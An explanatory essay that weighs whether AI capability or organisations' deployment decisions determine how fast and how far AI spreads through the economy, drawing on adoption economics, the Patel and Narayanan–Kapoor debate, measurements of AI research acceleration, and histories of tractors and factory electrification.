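# Whether capability or deployment decisions determine how fast and how far AI spreads across the economy

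## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering a customer. Many commercial systems now use large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then handle many different tasks. These systems have spread unevenly. Software developers adopted them within a few years, while organisations have been more cautious where a mistake can kill someone or take away their freedom.

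People who study this unevenness disagree about its cause. Some hold that the systems cannot yet do the work, and that use will follow once they can. Others think the systems could already do far more than organisations ask of them, and that habits, costs and laws cause the delay. A second dispute, about reach rather than pace, is whether AI could control many sectors of an economy together only if it were highly capable, or whether quite ordinary systems could do so if people chose to hand them enough of the work. Settling one dispute would not settle the other. For instance, capability might determine how quickly hospitals buy AI, while a careless transfer of authority to weak systems could still give AI control of many sectors together.

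### From a new method to a delegated decision

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity and the internet. It separates several stages that people conflate in everyday talk. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy over time.

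For example, researchers might develop a language model that can hold a spoken conversation, with no immediate effect on dental patients. A software company then uses the model to build a booking assistant that answers a dental practice's phone, with a link to the practice's calendar and a routine for emergencies. One practice buys the assistant, and others do so over some years. At first the assistant only proposes appointments, and the receptionist confirms them. Later the practice may let it reschedule patients, refuse late cancellations or waive fees without asking anyone. This last step is delegation, which means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act, beyond using it for advice.

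Capability here means what an AI system can do when it is given the task, the tools and the information. A clinic's booking assistant may be capable of booking appointments but book none because it cannot see the calendar. A deployment decision is a choice by a developer, an organisation or a government about whether, where and with what authority to use an AI system. The clinic makes a deployment decision when it switches the assistant on only at weekends, and a health regulator makes one when it forbids the assistant to advise on pain.

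The weekend practice counts as an adopter, though it does little of its work with AI. Intensity of use measures how much of its work an organisation does with AI, and it can grow when adoption does not. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the volume of text produced by the business version of OpenAI's ChatGPT grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that had adopted it before June 2025, so a count of adopters would have missed that half.

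### What would count as unified control

Unified control means that one AI system, a group of systems acting together, or one owner of such systems steers decisions in many sectors. A developer can have a large market share without having this control. If dental practices, banks and freight companies all use one developer's models, they share a supplier, as they might share an electricity company, but each still pursues its own aims, and the developer does not choose who gets a loan.

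Common direction exists only when decisions in those sectors follow one set of aims, because an owner gives all the systems the same instructions or because the systems coordinate among themselves. Even then, the bank's directors may be able to overrule the system or move to a rival. Authority becomes exclusive when no manager, court or regulator can in practice reverse the decisions or take the power back. A dominant supplier could be a step towards this if it used its position to steer its customers or if they could no longer leave, but neither can be inferred from sales figures alone.

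The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay predicts that people and organisations will mainly stay in control even when AI is far more advanced than today, and that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Evidence against this forecast would have to show direction and authority shifting to AI, since rising use alone is compatible with it.

### A simple model of adoption

Economists usually treat the spread of a technology as the combined result of many separate decisions to adopt it. An organisation adopts AI when the value it expects from AI at capability c, v(c), is at least its own cost of adopting, k.

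The cost k covers much more than the licence. Hall's (2004) survey, *Innovation and Diffusion*, gives the example of a household or office replacing its wired internet connection with a wireless one. The buyer pays for the equipment and a technician, but also spends time reconfiguring computers and teaching everyone else to use them. For networked computer systems in firms, Hall cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of adoption was about ten times that of the hardware.

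Suppose the cost of adopting AI varies across 100 firms in even steps from $1,000 to $100,000. If AI is worth $20,000 to each firm, the 20 firms with costs up to that amount adopt it. If a better model doubles the value to $40,000, 40 firms adopt. If the model stays the same but cheaper training and simpler contracts halve every firm's cost, the costs run from $500 to $50,000, and 40 firms again adopt. Adoption here depends only on the ratio of value to cost, so someone who sees it rise from 20 firms to 40 cannot tell which of the two changed.

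Prices do not settle whether capability or deployment decisions drive the spread of AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, divide the fall in the effective price of AI into improvements in capability and cuts in the price of a unit of service, but doubling capability lowers the effective price as much as halving the unit price does. The shape of the adoption curve does not settle the question either. Adoption typically follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Hall shows that this shape arises when adopters benefit by different amounts, but also when everyone would gain equally and hears of the technology from neighbours at different times, in which case use spreads without any change in value or cost.

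The simple rule also leaves out timing. Much of the cost is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it, so the firm is choosing between adopting now and adopting later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that watches AI improve unpredictably and must decide when to commit. Uncertainty makes the firm wait for a higher level of AI before deploying. That level is also proportional to the firm's sunk cost and inversely proportional to its skill in using AI, so a firm with half the cost and twice the skill of another commits at a quarter of the AI level. Two firms facing identical technology can therefore have different capability thresholds, meaning the level of ability below which AI is of little use for a job and above which use rises sharply.

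### Comparisons that separate the causes

Researchers have separated such causes before, when they could measure each one. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910 but bought few before 1920, although the price fell most sharply in those years. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reviews work by Manuelli and Seshadri that tracks price, quality and wages separately. During the rapid adoption of 1935 to 1948, tractor quality rose a little before 1940 and then hardly changed, and the price stayed roughly constant, but farm wages rose steeply. The tractor became worth buying because the labour it saved had become expensive. In the model's terms, v rose while c hardly changed, so a rise in value does not always reflect a rise in capability.

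For AI, one useful comparison is between organisations that have the same system. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed firms that gave workers Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and found that average usage rates ranged from 6.3% in one firm to 75% in another. The tool was the same, so it cannot explain the gap, but differences in the work might, because the assistant can be good at one firm's tasks and poor at another's. The researchers also could not observe many of the other differences between firms, such as training and management.

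In *Mapping AI into Production*, a study of 515 high-growth startups, researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) note in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the experiment held tools and training fixed. The informed firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others, with the largest gains among the top tenth. So not knowing where to use AI was holding these firms back at a constant level of capability. The experiment did not vary the model, so it cannot show whether a better one would have helped them more.

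The reverse comparison changes the model while the organisation stays the same. A US export control directive made this possible in June 2026 by cutting off all access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5, most of whom fell back on a model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of their proposed code changes that entered the project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, but the margin of error ran from -1.4 to +4.3, a range that includes zero. Five ordinary model upgrades produced no detectable rise either.

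This is good evidence only that these developers gained little from extra capability on the tasks they were already handing over. Nearly 95% of changes went through even before the upgrades, which left little room for improvement, and the developers mostly approved their own work. The number of changes completed per week had more room to rise, but Hua's estimate of +2.4% is imprecise and consistent with a gain of 10%. The developers had also had Fable 5 for only three days before the cut-off. The comparison requires a period short enough that the organisation doesn't change, so it cannot show what people would hand over after months with a stronger model.

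Over longer periods, the effects of better models are again hard to separate from the effects of growing use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through three major model releases. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use, but AI users showed no clear extra gain over non-users after any release. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, too few for a firm comparison, and AI use was already rising when each new model came out.

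### How a hard threshold arises

In the example of the 100 firms, adoption rises steadily, with one more firm adopting AI for every extra $1,000 of value. A sharp threshold requires another mechanism, such as human checking.

In the dental practice example, a receptionist paid $30 an hour spends four minutes on a call, which costs $2. If the assistant takes the call and the receptionist spends three minutes checking the booking, the cost is $1.50, excluding the price of the assistant. If an uncaught mistake costs the practice $50 and a check catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile as long as the assistant makes mistakes on more than 3% of calls. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 3% therefore saves nothing, but reducing it further to 1% lets the practice drop the check, which cuts the expected cost per call to 50 cents and the receptionist's time to zero.

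Demirer and colleagues build the same logic into a model of work as a sequence of steps. When AI does one step between two human steps, a person must check the result. When AI does several neighbouring steps in a chain, a person checks only the final output. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a good result in about half of cases, while three that each succeed 95% of the time do so in about 86%. Better AI may therefore change little until the firm finds it worthwhile to rearrange the work and hand several steps to AI at once. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that AI does consecutive steps together far more often than would happen by chance. This fits the theory but does not show a firm crossing that threshold.

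The threshold depends on more than the AI. In the dental example, the 3% is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake cost $5,000, the practice would go on checking until errors fell to 0.03%. If patients bore half of the $50 loss, the practice would stop at 6%, even though checking would still be worthwhile if patients' losses were counted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a more general concern in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that people's capacity to verify what AI does grows slowly, and that firms that can pass losses to others have reason to deploy systems unchecked. Their argument is theoretical, but human review did decline under a growing workload at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of code changes there tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%,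 and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, although it is a coarse measure of quality.

### Necessary conditions and binding constraints

People often argue that because AI must be capable in order to spread, a lack of capability is what stops it from spreading. But capability is a necessary condition, and a necessary condition need not be the binding constraint. The booking assistant also needs a telephone line, and no one thinks that telephone lines determine how fast it spreads. The binding constraint is the factor that would speed up diffusion most if it were relaxed at a given moment.

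Suppose a law bars 60 of the 100 firms from using AI, whatever their costs, and that the barred firms are representative of all 100. At a value of $20,000, eight of the remaining 40 adopt. Doubling the value would raise that number to 16, while repealing the law instead would raise it to 20. The law therefore limits adoption more than the value does in this case, although no firm would adopt a useless system. If the law bars only 20 firms, 16 adopt at the original value, and doubling the value would raise that number to 32, while repeal would raise it only to 20. Which factor matters more can therefore differ between sectors and change from year to year. It also depends on how large a change in each factor is realistic, since a doubling of value and the repeal of a law have no common unit.

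The dispute over pace is about which constraint is binding, and the two kinds of comparison above are suited to testing that. The claim that unified control needs highly capable AI states a necessary condition, so a single clear case would refute it. In such a case, limited systems would have come under common direction and gained exclusive authority over several sectors because people handed the decisions over to them. The lack of such a case would prove much less, since organisations may not yet have delegated enough for one to arise.

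## The view that capability sets the pace

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds that, outside programming, AI spreads slowly because it cannot yet do most of the work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismissed the usual talk of slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for overlooking how much the models lack. A year later he added a second argument, that AI may soon automate AI research and that this would supply the abilities every other sector needs.

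### Skilled immigrants and drop-in workers

Companies hire people all the time and rarely redesign the business to do so. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who disputes the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate. Byrnes argues that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants find a place in a foreign economy immediately, and that an AI with the full range of human abilities could do so in the same way. Such an AI would be a drop-in worker, able to take over a job as a new employee would, without the employer redesigning the work.

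Patel thinks a drop-in worker would be easier to take on than any person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. With AI, a firm could start another copy of a worker that had already done the job well. Companies across the economy are not taking on AI workers in this way, so Patel concludes that drop-in workers do not exist yet.

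In the simple model of adoption, capability mattered only because it raised the value of AI to a firm. Patel's argument implies that it also lowers the firm's cost of adopting, since a capable system does part of the work of setting itself up. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 firms adopt when AI is worth $20,000. If a better system learns each firm's routines by itself and cuts every firm's cost by 80%, the highest cost falls from $100,000 to $20,000 and all 100 firms adopt, although the finished work is worth no more than before. Someone who had watched these firms struggle with staff training and messy records would have blamed deployment, when all they needed was a more capable system. This is a strength of Patel's view, but it covers only the costs of work that a system can do itself, so a law that bars 60 of the firms from adopting would still limit the spread of AI.

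### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important ability AI lacks is continual learning, which means learning on the job and retaining the lessons. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes people useful. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job involves a hundred such small judgements that change from day to day. Building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved, while a human assistant needs only a few corrections.

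The dental practice has the same problem. Suppose one dentist dislikes extracting teeth late on Fridays, because complications then fall on the weekend. A receptionist told this once will remember it and probably become wary of booking other risky procedures at that hour. An AI assistant without continual learning follows the rule only if someone writes it into the instructions, and someone has to add each new rule the same way.

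Patel also pointed out that the developers were paying for environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be wasted effort if models were about to learn on the job. He granted that it makes sense to teach a common tool once instead of in every firm. Spending on such tools is therefore weak evidence that models won't soon learn on the job, and his case rests on skills specific to one company, for which he saw no efficient way to train a model.

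### Revenue against wages

Patel argued that AI developers' low revenue shows how far their models fall short of knowledge workers. These workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the developers' revenue at roughly a ten-thousandth of that. If AI matched the workers, he argued, companies would willingly spend trillions on it.

The arithmetic is off by about a factor of ten. If wages are $30 trillion, a gap of four orders of magnitude implies revenue of $3 billion. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a month earlier that his company alone expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. That makes the ratio of wages to revenue at most 1,500, or about three orders of magnitude. Even with wages of $90 trillion, the gap would be less than four orders of magnitude.

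The gap has since narrowed. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. If that rate had lasted all year, revenue would have grown from $20 billion to $160 billion by the end of 2026, and the gap would be a little over two orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation from the spring, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

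A gap of that size would still be large, but it is a poor measure of how much ability AI lacks, because revenue is what customers pay, which can be far less than the work is worth to them. If AI did for $1 what a person does for $100, it could take over all knowledge work and still earn only a hundredth of what the workers did. Patel himself expects fierce competition between developers to continue, and competition pushes prices down. His better explanation for why impressive models earn little is that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so a model that equals the median employee on a test may be worth much less than the comparison suggests.

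### What the comparison with immigrants leaves out

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, replied to Patel that organisations hold much unwritten knowledge. An AI worker might read every file in the company and still not know which of two conflicting procedures people follow, or whose objection can stop a project. Immigrants find out by watching, asking and making small mistakes that colleagues forgive. This is partly a matter of capability, as Patel could answer, because it again requires continual learning. But the AI must also be present where people pass such knowledge on. Somebody has to let it into meetings and calls, and staff who fear for their jobs may not want to explain things to it.

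Immigrants also arrive with legal standing. Someone with a work permit can sign a contract, own property and answer in court for a mistake. An AI system can do none of this, so a person or company has to answer for it, however capable it becomes. Even legal standing may not be enough. A surgeon who moves abroad is as skilled as before but may have to wait for a licence before operating, so Byrnes's own example includes a constraint on deployment. The comparison works best for occupations that need no licence, such as programming.

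But Byrnes's immigrants are enterprising, and some start companies. AI workers in a new firm would not have to adapt to an existing firm's habits, and the new firm could take customers from competitors that refused to change. This weakens Mollick's objection more than the legal one, since a new clinic needs licensed doctors as much as an old one does.

Better models would not necessarily do the most to speed up diffusion today, even if Patel is right that no drop-in worker exists. The informed startups in *Mapping AI into Production* got more out of AI without better models. Byrnes's comparison is about an AI that matches people at every kind of work. With a less capable tool, a firm's gains depend a good deal on how it arranges work around the tool, and firms may be underusing the tools they have while they wait for better ones.

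### One success that would supply the rest

In December 2025 Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He ridiculed the hope of reaching it sooner by automating AI research. He thought a system that lacked a child's ability to learn was very unlikely to solve a problem researchers had worked on for most of a century.

Patel (2026) abandoned that position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. There is little evidence that such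 models can pose deep questions or open up new fields, but solving the problem did not require either ability.

Patel argues that AI research needs that talent even less. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas it brings, while AI developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. A machine can test such changes continuously. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Others had already identified its central ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas, which current models have, would be enough to find many more such improvements.

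Whether these improvements spread from AI research to every other sector depends on how general they are. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes current models as worse than people at almost everything, and complains that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He still thinks missing abilities hold AI back, and has changed only his forecast of when they will come. GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3, a model from 2020, at practically everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. Earlier gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, spread in this way. Researchers first developed these models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then proved useful in many other fields.

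Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about this. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot, and weaknesses such as the models' need for large amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn flexibly from any kind of experience. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

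### How much faster AI research has become

The most direct estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and headcount. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying calculation, in which scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

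That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to METR, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

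METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the acceleration may also come from the introduction of reasoning models rather than from AI labour. Epoch AI, a research group, found that capability has grown roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's baseline period. METR itself thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. There is good evidence of some speed-up at Anthropic, but little public evidence of how much of it is due to AI.

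In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated how much of its own research and development AI carries out. It took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its model Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. Leading a task roughly means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The rise is steep, but Claude models graded Claude's contribution, and a larger share of the tasks need not mean an equal gain in speed.

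OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns tasks and hours. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents, AI systems that work through tasks by themselves, were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures machine time and does not mean that research output grew by the same factor. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown substantially. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

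OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. If researchers hand over only easy tasks, the rate overstates the agents' ability, and if they begin to hand over harder ones, it can fall even as the agents improve.

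More output can also overstate the gain in useful research. METR (2026) therefore surveyed users of AI tools about speed and value separately, because people may use AI to race through tasks they would otherwise have left undone. From the volume of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, METR (2026) estimated a more than twofold gain in their productivity, but warned that AI may write longer code for the same purpose and that some of the extra code may have little value.

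AI can spread unusually easily within the companies that develop it, because they own the models, employ programmers and do nearly all their work on computers. Both Patel and someone who thinks deployment sets the pace would predict rapid uptake there. A little more informative is the finding that researchers' use of coding agents at OpenAI grew faster than other teams' use, which suggests that the fit between the system and the work matters. But Fortune (2026) reports that a few people at OpenAI use many agents at once while most use them sparingly and hesitantly, so use varies widely even at the company that makes the models.

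### How far research can accelerate on fixed computing power

Kokotajlo's forecast then requires a feedback loop in which AI finds better methods and those methods produce better AI, through many orders of magnitude, with roughly the same chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that the loop would run that far.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. AI improves because developers use more computing power for training and find better methods. Suppose that each contributes half of normal progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes labour and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the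 pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments, so tripling the pace on the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine times, raised to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy discoveries first.

Doubling the pace of progress is impressive, but needing ten times the labour to do it shows how strongly computing power already limits research. On the same assumptions, quadrupling the pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast (0.5 + 7 × 0.5 = 4), which would take 49 times the labour. AI labour might grow that quickly, since each new model is better and developers can run many copies, although the copies compete with experiments for chips. The formula may also overstate how easily labour can replace experiments. If so, untested ideas will pile up for lack of chips, and adding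 more AI researchers will achieve little.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early ceiling, though one more year of acceleration would fall far short of the loop that Kokotajlo expects. Cotra finds some support for the tenfold figure in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it gave a staff survey little weight because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

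### Whether faster research escapes diffusion or postpones it

Even a large acceleration in AI research might not produce what hospitals or freight companies need. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to surpass people at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but he does not think the resulting models would be dramatically different in nature.

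In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives a reason why models might not gain the missing abilities. Models become good at what they can practise, and programming is unusual because programmers have left the work itself on the internet. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing it step by step. Learning from far fewer examples does not help a model when there are no examples. Simulation can't fully replace real data either, because customers reveal many of their preferences only when they face a real choice. Reed concludes that developers must either deploy their systems widely to obtain the data or run businesses in those sectors themselves, which also takes time and money. Slow diffusion would then hold back capability, the reverse of Patel's claim.

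Patel's best answer is again the example of the immigrant. People start new jobs without a database of other people's practice, and an AI with human-like continual learning could do the same. Developers can also measure the ability to learn directly, for instance by testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Reed doubts that developers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. METR's doubling doesn't settle the disagreement, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where both Patel and Reed would expect progress. Reed also notes that in one standard programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This suggests that tests can mislead even in the field with the most data, but it doesn't rule out the broader learning that Patel expects.

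But even if Patel is right about learning, an AI system that can learn on the job must first be adopted. A hospital has to let the system in and give it access to records, and somebody has to be responsible for its mistakes. Automated AI research therefore only postpones diffusion. It could make the later spread much faster, because a system that trains itself and adapts to existing routines removes many of the costs that now deter firms. It would do less to speed up the changes needed outside the firm. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more mechanical power.

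The two forecasts should be easier to tell apart if AI research becomes fully automated. Patel expects that within about a year of that point, models would begin to do jobs in unrelated sectors that nobody had specially trained them for. Reed expects models to keep gaining abilities one sector at a time, first in sectors where customers have let developers learn from their work.

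## The view that deployment sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think Patel has the order of causes wrong. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, because each stage has its own limits on speed and better models remove few of them.

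### A speed limit at each stage

AI invention has been fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could slow down, since AI researchers tend to focus on popular ideas and once neglected neural networks for decades, but little in their argument depends on whether it does.

Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes do harm. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, mastered chess in a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. This took them more than two decades because they could not safely expand testing much from one round to the next. An agent that books travel does less harm when it fails, but a firm still can't let it ruin thousands of trips so that it can learn. Much of what such agents need to know is also unwritten,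 so developers may have to repeat the loop in every sector and sometimes in every organisation.

A product can also be accurate on average but too unreliable to use without supervision. Suppose two booking assistants each handle 95% of calls correctly. One fails only when a caller wants to move several appointments, so the dental practice can pass those calls to the receptionist. The other fails at random, so someone has to check every call. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-authored a proposal, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy.

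Adoption requires people to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Diffusion also requires changes that no single user can make. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of delay.

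"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that its argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Suppose a new method takes one year to invent, three to turn into a product, six for most firms to adopt and ten more for them to reorganise around it. The whole process takes 20 years, and it would still take 19 if AI research made invention instant. This assumes that better methods don't speed up the later stages. If they also cut those stages to one, two and four years, the total would fall to seven. Most objections to the normal technology thesis are about those later stages.

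### A tool that passed its tests

Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, offered a tool to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is a consequence of the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Suppose the old records contain 100 patients with sepsis, 80 of whom were already taking antibiotics for it. A model that only checks for the prescription finds those 80, and it does just as well when validated on other old records, because they contain the same clue. On a ward, the tool is useful only before a doctor suspects sepsis, when nobody has yet prescribed antibiotics for it.

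This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that organisations hold back capable systems. The tool lacked the capability to predict sepsis from what was known on the ward, and the validation didn't reveal this. So a hospital can't infer what a system will do from the developer's test results. If hospitals therefore insist on their own trials, adoption will be slow even for tools that work.

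Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. The researchers attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution. Another possible explanation is that the available records are of little use for predicting what a person will do, so a newer method would hardly improve the predictions and there would be little reason to switch.

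### Limits outside the AI system

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI produces benefits and harm when people use it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add that AI often speeds up work that was not a bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made it efficient. In law and scientific research, competition can also absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write briefs twice as fast, they may write twice as many, but the judge has no more time to read them.

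They expect slow effects even if capability grows quickly, so they warned readers not to treat disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence for their view, or a future breakthrough as evidence against it. That is consistent, but it means that news about models can hardly test the thesis. Testing it requires cases where people had a capable technology and were slow to use it.

The guide gives one small example of deployment setting the pace. ChatGPT offered reasoning models, labeled "thinking", for almost a year, and fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then selected such a model automatically when a question called for it, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. GPT-5 was also a new model, which may explain part of the increase. But those users already had access to the earlier reasoning models, and the change in the product increased use in a way that the models'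 abilities alone had not.

### Factories built around the electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, factories mostly added electric motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning a section of shafting that drove several machines ("group drive"). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how the larger gains came in the 1920s with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of near a shaft. Buildings could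 have a single storey and lighter walls because they no longer had to support heavy shafts overhead. One department could also change its layout without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

The effect on output was large and widespread. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was over 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80% in the same decade.

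David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the fact that replacing an old factory that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building. The owner keeps the steam factory because it is $10,000 a year cheaper. If cheaper power and a better layout cut the new factory's running cost to $60,000, its full cost falls to $90,000 and replacing the old one early becomes worthwhile.

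So electrification supports the deployment view, but with qualifications. The real price of electricity fell substantially only after about 1914, partly because power stations became more efficient and partly because regulatory changes let large regional utilities grow. Real industrial wages were also 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to these developments occurring together, so we can't tell how much of it factory redesign would have achieved alone. The 40-year delay is a poor guide to how long firms need to reorganise around AI, because electricity was expensive for much of that time.

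### Tractors that could not work in corn

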